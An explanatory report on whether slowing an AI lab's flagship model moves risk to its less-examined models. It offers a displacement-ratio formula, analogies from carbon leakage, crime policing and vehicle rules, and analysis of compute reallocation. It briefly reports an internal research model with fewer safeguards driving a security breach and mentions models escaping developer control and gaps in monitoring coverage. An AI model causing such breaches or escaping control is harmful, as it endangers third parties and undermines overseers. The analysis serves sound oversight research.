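# Does slowing an AI lab's flagship model move risk to its less-examined models?

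## What a lab slows, and what else it is running

In AI development, displacement is the possibility that slowing work on a company's most capable model raises the risk from its other models. This became a practical question in 2026, when leading developers interrupted training and held back releases for safety reasons. In August OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. A company that pauses training still has the same data centers, researchers and paying customers. It can leave its chips idle or use them for something else. Its researchers can move to safety work or to a different model, and its customers can wait or use the models already on sale.

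The AI industry now uses "pacing" to mean deliberately moderating the speed of frontier development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the post that disclosed the pause, describes smaller-scale training and evaluations that continued while the big run was paused. Product work, most deployment and most research also continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). If some of this work grows because the flagship has slowed, and if that work gets less testing, part of the safety gain is lost. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and a slowdown could also make the other models safer.

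### One company, many models

The flagship model is the most capable model a company is developing or selling, and it draws most of the outside attention. The company also has cheaper general models, specialized models, older models and models used only internally. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, covers many models besides the flagship and shows the range as of November 2026. Prices are per million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

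| Kind of model | Name | Input / output price |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 |
| Cheaper general model | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 |
| Cheapest general model | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| Cybersecurity specialist | GPT-6 Cyber | $20 / $100 |
| Life-sciences specialist | GPT-6 Rosalind | $10 / $50 |
| Previous flagship | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 |
| Customers' own versions of an older model | GPT-4.1 | $3 / $12 |

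Another general model, GPT-6.1 Terra, falls between Sol and Luna in price. A specialized model can also be a major product. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI sells only through a trusted-access program, costs two and a half times as much as the flagship. OpenAI no longer lets new customers train their own versions of GPT-4.1, but existing versions keep running until the company retires their base models.

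In late August 2026, days after OpenAI announced its pause, its *Models* page had more than ninety entries, some of them deprecated, going back to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The flagship on that page was GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra replaced it within weeks, and "Sol" became the name of the second tier. So a model one step below the flagship may be stronger than anything the company sold a few months earlier.

Anthropic has a range similar to OpenAI's. Its *Models overview* lists Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, along with models as old as Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Claude Mythos 5 has the same abilities as Claude Fable 5 but lacks its safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, and is available only to participants in a restricted program. When Fable 5's filters catch a query, a weaker model answers instead.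 At the June 2026 launch, this was Claude Opus 4.8. The product is therefore designed to move some use from the flagship to the next model down.

Price lists don't include research models, which companies train for experiments and don't intend to sell. These models can be powerful. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's released products, mainly drove a July 2026 security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

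### How one model becomes several

In pretraining, a model first learns to predict text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model is fluent but hard to direct. Then, in a reinforcement learning (RL) run, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI credits the model to its work on both stages and on alignment, the effort to make a system behave as its developers intend and respond to human oversight.

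A company can make new models from an existing one at a fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of data or tasks, for example to turn a general model into a legal or medical one. Distillation trains a new, usually smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Compression shrinks a model so that it runs on less hardware. Any model produced by these processes, or by further training, is a derivative.

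A model family is all the models that share a base model or training lineage, including derivatives. Companies use the phrase more loosely. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* uses "Claude model family" for the whole product range, from Fable to Haiku. A shared brand or version number does not prove a shared lineage, and two models with unrelated names may derive from the same model.

Scrutiny here means everything that could reveal a problem with a model: capability tests, alignment tests, monitoring in use, and review by outsiders. The public sees much of this through the system card, which a company publishes alongside a model to report its tests and safeguards. The company's safety framework is a published policy that sets which capabilities trigger which tests and protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an independent evaluation group,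 found that these frameworks share features such as a schedule for testing and conditions for halting development.

The thresholds matter for displacement because they decide when the rules apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal duties such as those in the European Union's AI Act. This second framework relies on legal thresholds for computing power.

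### Four things a company can slow

"OpenAI slowed Astra" could describe several different decisions, and each leaves different resources free.

Stopping a pretraining run frees the biggest block of hardware, because pretraining uses a very large number of chips on a single job for a long time. It also frees the engineers who keep the job running. The interrupted run leaves the company without a new finished model that staff could use or that could help train smaller models.

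An RL run begins with a model that already works. Stopping the run frees the chips that were generating and scoring attempts, along with the practice environments and the people who build them. The company also keeps the partly trained model, which researchers can still study, fine-tune or distill. OpenAI's August pause stopped an RL run. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer.

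Internal deployment can slow while training continues. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long-running tasks after limited internal use exposed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. A pause like this frees the computing capacity that was serving employees' requests. The employees presumably continue their work with another model.

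Delaying a public release frees the least computing capacity, because training is over and the chips have already moved to other work. It frees only the capacity the company would have needed to serve customers. Staff can keep using the finished model unless the company also restricts internal use. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its first Astra model because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In late September, it held back an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems (quoted in Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

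Safeguards also differ between these settings. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company relies on sealed-off test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale after release. A model that stays longer at one stage spends more time under that stage's safeguards.

### What the displacement claim requires

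The claim is that when a company slows its flagship model, activity moves to its other models, those models get less scrutiny, and the risk they pose is large enough to matter. The claim depends on all three, and any one can be false even if the others are true.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, the day after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* (Schenck, 2026) describes the top model going back for repairs while progress continued on the rest of the range. OpenAI had very likely planned the launch before it withheld Astra, since it fell on the day of the company's annual developer conference, so the timing is weaker evidence of displacement than it appears. Customers who wanted the best model could also stay with GPT-6 Astra, which remained on sale. Establishing displacement would require knowing how much activity the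 other models gained because of the delay, which can't be determined from the two dates.

The evidence is stronger that spare computing capacity would be used. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because demand for Astra had left it short of capacity. But the capacity would not necessarily go to dangerous work. During the August slowdown, OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority access to its newly secured research environments.

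In 2025, Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies use in-house systems with minimal checks, but said there was no public evidence either way. OpenAI has since reported that before the summer of 2026, its monitoring focused on frontier models in internal use and on frontier RL runs, which it considered the most dangerous. It said this monitoring did not cover every training run or every use of a model with tools. The claim that slowing a flagship model moves risk to less-examined models depends on gaps like this, and this account is evidence that one existed at OpenAI up to that date.

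Skeptics can most easily dispute the size of the risk, because it depends on what the less-examined models can do. Stix and colleagues argue that small, specialized systems are in most cases less likely to pose severe risks when a company uses them internally, because they are less capable. They allow a few exceptions, such as models that monitor other models. Shifting work from a flagship to a transcription tool would therefore hardly matter, but the nearest alternative to a flagship is seldom so limited. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* presents that model as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of the price. A close match on these commercial skills does not prove a close match in, say, the ability to attack computer networks, but it does make it hard to assume that the second-best model is harmless.

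Slowing the flagship could just as plausibly make a lab's other models safer, because the problems that prompt a slowdown are often in shared infrastructure, and repairs to it protect every model that runs there. After the July breach, OpenAI required its new monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model of "Sol capability or higher", which includes models well below Astra. The monitoring also uses roughly 20 percent of the computing power spent on running the monitored models, so it takes up some of the capacity that a pause frees. But the requirement doesn't cover models weaker than Sol, and only Astra has to be monitored whenever anyone runs it with tools.

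Distillation offers another reason for optimism. If smaller models learn from the flagship, a six-month delay to the flagship should delay them too, though this depends on which of the four things the company has slowed. Halting pretraining leaves the smaller models without a new flagship to learn from, but if the company delays only the public release, it can still use the finished flagship to train smaller models and sell them. On balance, these effects could raise or lower the risk from other models, so it helps to express the result as a displacement ratio, which is the risk added elsewhere divided by the risk removed from the slowed model.

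### Earlier arguments that a pause will backfire

The worry that slowing AI could make matters worse is older than any of these models. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a debate over pauses followed. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, predicted that a pause by some governments would drive research underground and abroad, and that the least safety-minded researchers would move to labs in countries that had not paused. Hardware would keep improving during the pause. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows sixteenfold in ten years, and developers could use all of that growth at once when the pause ended. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate, lists this "compute overhang" among the main objections to a short pause.

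Most of these mechanisms depend on a rival company or country continuing while the first one stops. Commentary on the 2026 slowdowns has also focused largely on rivals. Nick Moës, who directs the policy group The Future Society, warned that OpenAI could lose its place to Anthropic if it slowed alone, and eWeek reported similar doubts from other researchers.

One item on Belrose's list anticipates displacement inside a single company. Belrose predicted that law-abiding labs would exploit loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model, for instance by building systems with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that used them more efficiently. The essay spends three sentences on this and says only that it would distort research in ways that are hard to predict. The remedy for this case differs from the others on the list because one company controls all the models involved. OpenAI cannot order Anthropic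 to stop, but the executives who halt a flagship run also decide how to use the freed chips, and they can extend the halt or the testing to any other model they own.

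## How to calculate whether risk has moved

A simple model of the displacement ratio combines how dangerous the replacement work is with how well the company checks it.

Divide the company's activity into lines of work, such as training the flagship, experimenting with research models, and serving released models to customers. For each line i, the hazard h_i is the expected harm from one unit of activity, say an hour's use of one chip, if nobody checked it. Scrutiny removes a share s_i of this hazard, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). The risk that remains per unit of activity is:

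r_i = h_i(1 − s_i)

Suppose the company takes A units of activity away from the flagship, which is line f. This removes A × r_f of risk. If a share φ_i of that activity goes to line i, it adds A × φ_i × r_i of risk there. The displacement ratio D is the sum of these additions divided by the risk removed. A appears in both and cancels out:

D = Σ φ_i r_i / r_f

The symbol Σ means the sum over every line except the flagship. Chips that stay idle add nothing, so the shares can total less than 1.

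The company's overall risk falls by A × r_f × (1 − D). If D is 0.3, added risk on the other lines cancels 30 percent of the direct reduction, but the slowdown still helps. If D is above 1, the slowdown leaves the company with more risk than before. If D is below 0, risk on the other lines also falls, so total risk falls by more than the direct reduction. Shares and risks are never negative, so the formula can't produce a negative D without an extra term for safeguards that spread to the other lines.

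Climate researchers use a ratio of the same form. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that cut them, divided by the reduction inside. A rate above 100 percent would mean that one region's cuts raise global emissions. The IPCC cites studies suggesting this is unlikely, partly because the energy-intensive industries that might move abroad produce only 15 to 20 percent of industrialized countries' carbon dioxide. An AI company would similarly need to estimate how much of the flagship's work could move. But while a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, the hazard of an hour of computing depends on which line uses it, so calculating D requires a hazard estimate for every line. Relative estimates are enough, for example that a research model is about 80 percent as hazardous as the flagship.

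### A worked example

The numbers in this table are hypothetical. The last two columns show two ways to divide the activity taken from the flagship.

| Line of work | Hazard (h) | Share removed by scrutiny (s) | Remaining risk (r) | Shares, case A | Shares, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 10 | 0.8 | 2 | – | – |
| Research models | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Small models | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
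| Serving released models | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In case A, half of the freed activity goes to serving customers. The added risk is 0.8 from research models, 0.3 from small models and 0.1 from serving, or 1.2 in total. Dividing this by the flagship's risk reduction of 2 gives D = 0.6, so the company keeps 40 percent of the slowdown's direct benefit.

In case B, half goes to research models instead. The added risk is 2 + 0.3 + 0.04 = 2.34, and D = 1.17. The company would have been safer if it had not slowed down. Research models are less hazardous than the flagship in this example, but they carry twice its remaining risk because they get less scrutiny.

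Suppose scrutiny already removed 80 percent of the hazard from research models, as it does for the flagship. Their remaining risk would be 1.6 instead of 4, and D in case B would be 0.57, even though the chips are allocated the same way. A much smaller improvement would be enough to break even, because D falls to 1 once scrutiny removes about 59 percent of the research models' hazard.

More scrutiny of the flagship has the opposite effect. If scrutiny removed 90 percent of the hazard instead of 80, the flagship's remaining risk would be 1, and D would double to 1.2 in case A and 2.34 in case B. The better a company guards its flagship, the less risk a slowdown removes, and the less displacement it takes to cancel that reduction. Whether a slowdown helps therefore depends on where the activity goes and on the gap in scrutiny between the flagship and that destination, not on the size of the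 slowdown.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the activity that moves. A slowdown may also lead a company to improve its safeguards, which would reduce the risk from work already under way. If scrutiny of line i rises by Δs_i and the line already had A_i units of activity, that risk falls by A_i × h_i × Δs_i.

In another version of case B, the research models already had as much activity as the flagship gave up, and the slowdown itself prompts the company to raise scrutiny of those models from 0.5 to 0.8. The risk from existing research work falls by 2.4 for each unit of activity moved, while the moved activity adds 1.14 across all lines. The net change outside the flagship is −1.26, and D = −0.63. When the stronger scrutiny was in place before the slowdown, D was 0.57. The difference comes entirely from crediting the slowdown with making the existing research work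 safer.

In practice, it is hard to tell how much credit a pause deserves for a safety improvement. OpenAI began requiring monitoring of tool-using RL runs after the Hugging Face breach, and it might have done so even without a pause. If so, the requirement makes OpenAI's models safer but is not evidence about the effect of the pause.

Scrutiny (s_i) can also fall as activity increases, because each research run may get less attention when the same reviewers and monitoring systems have to cover more runs. The formula leaves out this effect because it uses a fixed s_i.

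Two other effects take time to appear. Slowing the flagship also delays the smaller models distilled from it, which may leave them less hazardous a year later than they would otherwise have been. Older models also stay in service longer, and although they are usually less capable than their replacements, they may have worse safeguards. In the example, an older model with half the flagship's hazard would still be riskier per unit of activity if scrutiny removed less than 60 percent of that hazard. D can therefore be above 1 in the first months of a slowdown and below 1 over several years, so any estimate needs a stated time period.

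Averages can also hide rare disasters. The formula gives the same expected harm for a line that causes four minor incidents a year and a line with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident 4,000 times as bad, though few people would treat them as equal. One remedy is to calculate D separately for each kind of harm, such as cyberattacks by customers and a model escaping its developer's control, since a slowdown could reduce one and increase the other.

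### When police patrols move crime

Criminologists have long studied whether targeted policing prevents crime or pushes it around the corner. They have a measure close to D, the weighted displacement quotient, which Bowers and Johnson introduced in 2003. Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, explain how it works. The researcher picks a target area (A) where police step in, a buffer area (B) where crime would most likely go, and a control area (C) that shows the general trend, and counts crimes in each before the operation (t0) and during it (t1):

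WDQ = (B_t1/C_t1 − B_t0/C_t0) / (A_t1/C_t1 − A_t0/C_t0)

The numerator is the change in the buffer area relative to the control area, and the denominator is the same change in the target area. When the operation works, the denominator is negative, so the quotient has the opposite sign from D. A value of −0.6 corresponds to D = 0.6, and anything below −1 means the operation was worse than doing nothing. A positive value means crime also fell in the buffer area. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, called this the reverse of displacement and explained it partly by offenders' uncertainty about how far the added risk extends. Ratcliffe and Breen found signs of it around the areas that police in Camden, New Jersey, patrolled more heavily in 2005.

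The choice of buffer area can change the answer. If the area is too large, it includes crime unrelated to the operation. Someone studying an AI company would have the same difficulty deciding which models could plausibly take on the flagship's work. Finding a control would be even harder. Growth in the use of a cheaper model after a delay means little without an estimate of how much its use would have grown anyway, and a rival's sales are a poor basis for that estimate because the delay may send customers to the rival.

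*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, such as better locks or lighting. The evaluations contained more than 570 separate checks for side effects. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that 26 percent of the checks found displacement and 27 percent found diffusion of benefits. For movement to nearby places, the figures were 23 and 37 percent. These percentages show how often each effect appeared and shouldn't be read as values of D. Only 13 of the studies allowed a calculation of the overall effect, and in those, displacement to nearby places was on average smaller than the direct gain. The counts are approximate because two reviewers judged whether the evidence in each check was "consistent with" displacement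 or diffusion (Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, *Appendix A*).

A much larger experiment in Bogotá gave a less encouraging result. In 2016 the city randomly assigned 1,919 street segments to eight months of extra police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and clean-up, both, or neither. Officers spent an extra 77 minutes a day, on top of the usual 92, on each of the 756 segments assigned more patrols. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, also tracked nearly 78,000 other segments within 250 meters. They estimated that the program prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets, while reported crime across the city rose by about 800, or 2 percent.

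Taken literally, this means about 900 extra crimes elsewhere and D = 9. But neither the 100 prevented crimes nor the citywide increase is statistically distinguishable from zero, and a ratio with such a small and uncertain denominator is close to meaningless. The range of plausible totals is more informative. The published version of the study, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), ruled out a citywide reduction in crime of more than 2 percent.

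The increase on any one nearby street was tiny and mattered only because there were so many streets. Many earlier studies could have missed it, because the median study of hot-spot policing had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and some looked only a block or two away. Similarly, a company with dozens of models could see little change in risk from any one model and still have a substantial total increase.

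The type of crime also made a difference in Bogotá. Property crimes rose by an estimated 990 across the city, while violent crimes fell by an estimated 177. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief kept off one street still wants money and tries another, whereas a violent impulse may pass. They also cite an experiment in India in which drunk drivers took other routes around police checkpoints.

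An AI company plans its work, so it is more like a thief with a motive than someone who turns violent on impulse. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists three conditions that make displacement likely: strong motivation, familiarity with the alternatives, and opportunities nearby. An AI company meets all three, since it has an incentive to use the chips it pays for and its staff already know its other models. Crime studies also measure less displacement because some people give up. After a crackdown on street prostitution in London, for example, many of the women left the trade. The benefits of policing can also spread because offenders are unsure where it applies. That uncertainty would have little effect in an AI company, where employees know which model is on hold. The crime reviews therefore probably understate how much activity would move to other models.

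Comparisons with displaced burglary may overstate the harm of displaced computing, however. Every displaced burglary does harm, but most of the computing that leaves a flagship run will harm no one, wherever it goes. An AI company's managers can also choose to send the freed chips to safety research, a kind of control that police don't have over burglars.

Displacement is also hard to detect in both fields. Offenders may turn to crimes that victims seldom report, or to places where researchers have no data. Similarly, a research model could have few recorded incidents because it is monitored so little.

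### Old cars and old power plants

Rules that apply only to new products can prolong the life of old ones. A stricter emissions standard for new cars makes them more expensive, so some buyers choose used cars instead. This raises the value of used cars, so owners repair vehicles they would otherwise have scrapped, and more old, dirty cars stay on the road.

*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) recounts how Gruenspecht tested this in 1982. Gruenspecht combined estimates of how sensitive new-car sales and scrapping were to prices with the cost of the 1981 American emissions standards, and calculated that new-car sales would fall by 2 to 5 percent over five years. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions would be about 1 percent higher than without the standards and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2 percent higher, while nitrogen oxide emissions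 would be lower throughout. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions would be 4.5 percent lower than without the standards and hydrocarbon emissions 15 percent lower. D was therefore above 1 at first for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons but below 1 for nitrogen oxides, and by 1990 it was below 1 for all three.

Jacobsen and van Benthem, in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, later measured the scrapping decision directly. They matched American vehicle registrations with used-car prices for 1999 to 2009 and used changes in the price of gasoline as a natural experiment. Expensive gasoline raises the resale value of efficient cars relative to inefficient ones, which let them isolate how owners respond to a car's value. A 1 percent rise in a used car's value reduced its chance of being scrapped by about 0.7 percent. They then used this figure to simulate tighter fuel-economy standards, which would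 save 7.1 billion gallons of gasoline by 2025 if scrapping did not change, but 6.2 billion if it did. The change in scrapping erased 13 to 16 percent of the expected savings across their main scenarios, and between 7 and 21 percent under other assumptions. That puts D at roughly 0.15, which is a real loss but far too small to cancel the policy's benefit.

Power plants are a closer parallel to moving work between AI models, because one utility can own both old and new plants. After 1977, new coal plants in the United States had to run scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from their exhaust. Scrubbers were expensive to run, so when demand was low, utilities cut output at the new plants and kept the old ones at full capacity. Another study that Stavins describes found that regulation raised the average age of plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant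 effect of age on emissions. Similarly, an AI company's customers could move to an older model in large numbers without clearly changing the harm.

Old plants also had to meet the new standards if their owners made major changes that increased emissions. This gave owners a reason to put off improvements, including some that would have reduced pollution. A slowdown that treats any retraining of an existing model as a new model could discourage safety fixes in the same way.

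The comparison with cars is imperfect. Newer cars pollute less, so keeping an old one on the road nearly always makes the air worse. Newer AI models are generally more capable, which raises their hazard, so an older model that stays in service may be safer than its replacement, though it may also be more dangerous. Cars can also last two decades, and millions of owners decide separately when to scrap them, whereas an AI company can retire an old model whenever it chooses and usually has a successor within months.

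### When cars become trucks

American fuel-economy rules have set separate standards for cars and light trucks, with easier targets for trucks. An SUV with a loaded-weight rating under 6,000 pounds can count as a car with two-wheel drive and as a truck with four-wheel drive. Among lighter SUVs, 77 percent met the definition of a truck in model year 2024, the highest share since at least 2000, according to the EPA (2026). Trucks of all kinds made up a record 66 percent of new vehicles that year, while sedans and wagons had fallen from more than 80 percent of the market in 1975 to less than 25 percent.

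Having a separate fuel economy standard for trucks explains only a small part of the shift from sedans to trucks. In work presented at the American Economic Association's 2020 session *Consumer Behavior and Passenger Vehicle Fuel Economy Regulation*, Jianwei Xing of Peking University modeled how people buy cars and how manufacturers price them, then simulated the market with a single standard for both classes. Xing estimated that the separate standard increased truck sales by 4.9 percent and cost society $2.83 billion in 2014. That increase is much too small to account for the decline of the sedan, so measuring displacement by the total growth of the less-regulated class would overestimate it many times over.

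Despite the shift toward less efficient types of vehicle, the fleet's average fuel economy rose from 13.1 miles per gallon in 1975 to 27.2 in 2024, and it more than doubled for every type except pickups. According to the EPA, the shift offset some of the gains the fleet would otherwise have made. This is displacement with D between 0 and 1, although the fleet averages alone can't show how much of the shift the rules caused.

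The truck category is the nearest precedent for the "frontier" loophole that Belrose predicted. An AI company has more freedom to use the loophole, because it decides for itself which of its models count as the flagship when it voluntarily commits to slowing down, whereas a carmaker has to give an SUV four-wheel drive and enough ground clearance to meet the government's definition of a truck. Displacement would also be harder to detect in AI. The EPA can measure a whole fleet in miles per gallon, but AI hazards have no common unit, so a fall in risk from one model and a rise in another don't automatically show up in the same total.

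## Where computers and staff go when a large training run stops

The amount of activity a slowdown can displace depends on how many computers and staff the slowed work was using. A final training run, which produces the model a company releases, uses a huge number of chips while it lasts but accounts for a small part of a lab's computing over a whole year.

### How a lab divides its computing

The most detailed public breakdown of computing spending is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing, used financial documents that OpenAI had shared with investors to estimate that the company spent $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on running models for customers. It also estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced from spring 2024 to spring 2025 cost about $500 million in total,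 or a tenth of the R&D computing spending.

The other nine-tenths went to experiments of various sizes, basic research, generating artificial training data and other development work. To see whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same estimate for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their computing costs when they went public. The table adds figures for Anthropic that Epoch AI took from press reports. For OpenAI in 2025, it combines the reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026) with the roughly even split between R&D and customers (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

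| Company and period | R&D computing | Serving customers | Final runs as a share of R&D computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | – |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% |

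The percentages for MiniMax and Z.ai cover slightly different periods from the dollar figures, and all the percentages have wide margins of error. They are also shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

Only rough figures are public for 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Sacra, a company that researches private firms, gives a projection of $14.1 billion for the cost of running OpenAI's models that year. If both figures hold and count the same things, less than a third of the computing budget would go to serving customers, and R&D would have grown much faster than sales.

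The 10 percent figure may also be out of date, especially for reinforcement learning (RL). In its 2024 estimate, Epoch AI assumed that training OpenAI's reasoning models took 1 to 30 percent as much computing as training their base models. Labs have since expanded RL, so halting a large RL run in 2026 could affect a bigger share of R&D than the old breakdown implies.

### Large for a month, small for a year

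The final training run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, may have occupied between a fifth and a half of the company's chips while it lasted. Epoch AI estimated that the run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of the time, for 90 to 165 days. OpenAI's whole fleet grew from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later, and the estimated share assumes it had about 200,000 in the middle of 2024.

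A mid-range version of the run, with 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour, would cost about $374 million. Halting it for two weeks would free $44 million of computing, less than 1 percent of that year's R&D total, yet the company could truthfully announce that it had stopped its biggest project.

A lab's research can expand while its flagship training run shrinks, so the size of its largest run is a poor guide to how much research it is doing. OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, but its total spending on R&D computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

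### What the freed chips can do next

A lab has to pay for its chips whether it uses them or not. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing on long-term contracts. Anthropic has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on future computing and infrastructure (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), but its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, leaving a tenth of the capacity idle for two weeks would waste about $150 million.

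Customers would readily use the spare capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing three- to fourfold. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that even record spending of nearly $700 billion by the largest cloud companies would not buy enough computing to meet demand. A company that owns its chips can also rent them to competitors, as SpaceX does with Anthropic and Google. A displacement ratio that counts only the company's own models would miss the work done on those rented chips.

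Chips from a stopped RL run can probably be switched to serving customers faster than to any other use. An RL run already spends much of its time generating text, so engineers mainly need to replace the model in training with a released one. They have to reassign chips in groups with enough memory to hold the released model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

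Small experiments are easy to start because researchers can divide a large cluster into many independent jobs. Starting another large training run takes longer unless the company has one ready, because it requires months of preparatory tests. Safety researchers can quickly expand tests they have already built, but some of their work requires the model the company has just restricted.

A large training run is easier to break up than to assemble because its chips constantly exchange results over fast links. Engineers can't easily replace a tightly connected cluster with chips scattered across several data centers. Denain and Wu account for link speed in their cost estimates by assuming that developers get less work out of Nvidia's H800, which can calculate as fast as the H100 but has slower memory and slower links to other chips. A lab that lends its main cluster to dozens of smaller projects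 during a pause would have to reclaim all of it before resuming the large run.

Different kinds of chips also need different software. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, but Anthropic divides its work among chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic says its system for assigning work across them took "years of significant investment to build," Forlini reports. That system should let Anthropic redirect freed chips more easily than a lab that had to adapt its software first.

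Some computing is harder for a lab to redirect. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI companies' models through their own cloud services, and a model's developer may have no control over the chips that run it there. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's computing in 2025 was used this way. This limits how much computing a lab can move from serving customers to research, but it doesn't stop the lab from using chips from a halted run to serve customers.

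Security rules can push work toward other models. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI began requiring Astra to run in higher-security research environments, so only other models could use the remaining capacity. In the RL work OpenAI analyzed, Astra used fewer chips the following week, and other models' gains offset about 85 percent of that loss, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). A lab can therefore redirect much of its experimental computing within days.

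### Progress from small experiments

Researchers usually test a new idea on a small model before using it in an expensive run. They might change the mix of training data or the network's design, then compare the result with an otherwise identical model. If the change helps, they repeat the test at several larger sizes and estimate its effect at full scale. Improvements found this way let a later large run produce an equally capable model with less computing, or a more capable one with the same amount.

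A common simplified model shows why this matters during a pause. Let C be a model's capability, T the computing used to train it and A the quality of the training methods:

C = A × T

A pause in scaling holds T fixed, but experiments can keep raising A. If methods improve by 50 percent during the pause and the company then resumes with the T it originally planned, the finished model scores 50 percent higher on this index than it would have without the pause.

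*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a reason to doubt that small experiments can do this much. Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of better methods depends heavily on scale. Improved methods multiplied efficiency tens of thousands of times for developers who kept increasing their training runs. Developers who stayed small saw much less improvement, closer to the gains from better hardware. Some valuable ideas look unimpressive in small tests, and an idea could even make a small model worse while making a large one better. Researchers without access to large runs might discard such ideas. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing could substantially slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

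*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which examines whether AI could rapidly improve itself, accepts that this finding rules out the simple formula. It offers an extreme alternative in which better methods raise capability only while T is greater than A. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 would double capability, but raising it further to 200 would add nothing until the developer had more computing power. In this model, a long limit on scaling would eventually stop progress, although some of the unused improvements could raise capability once scaling resumed.

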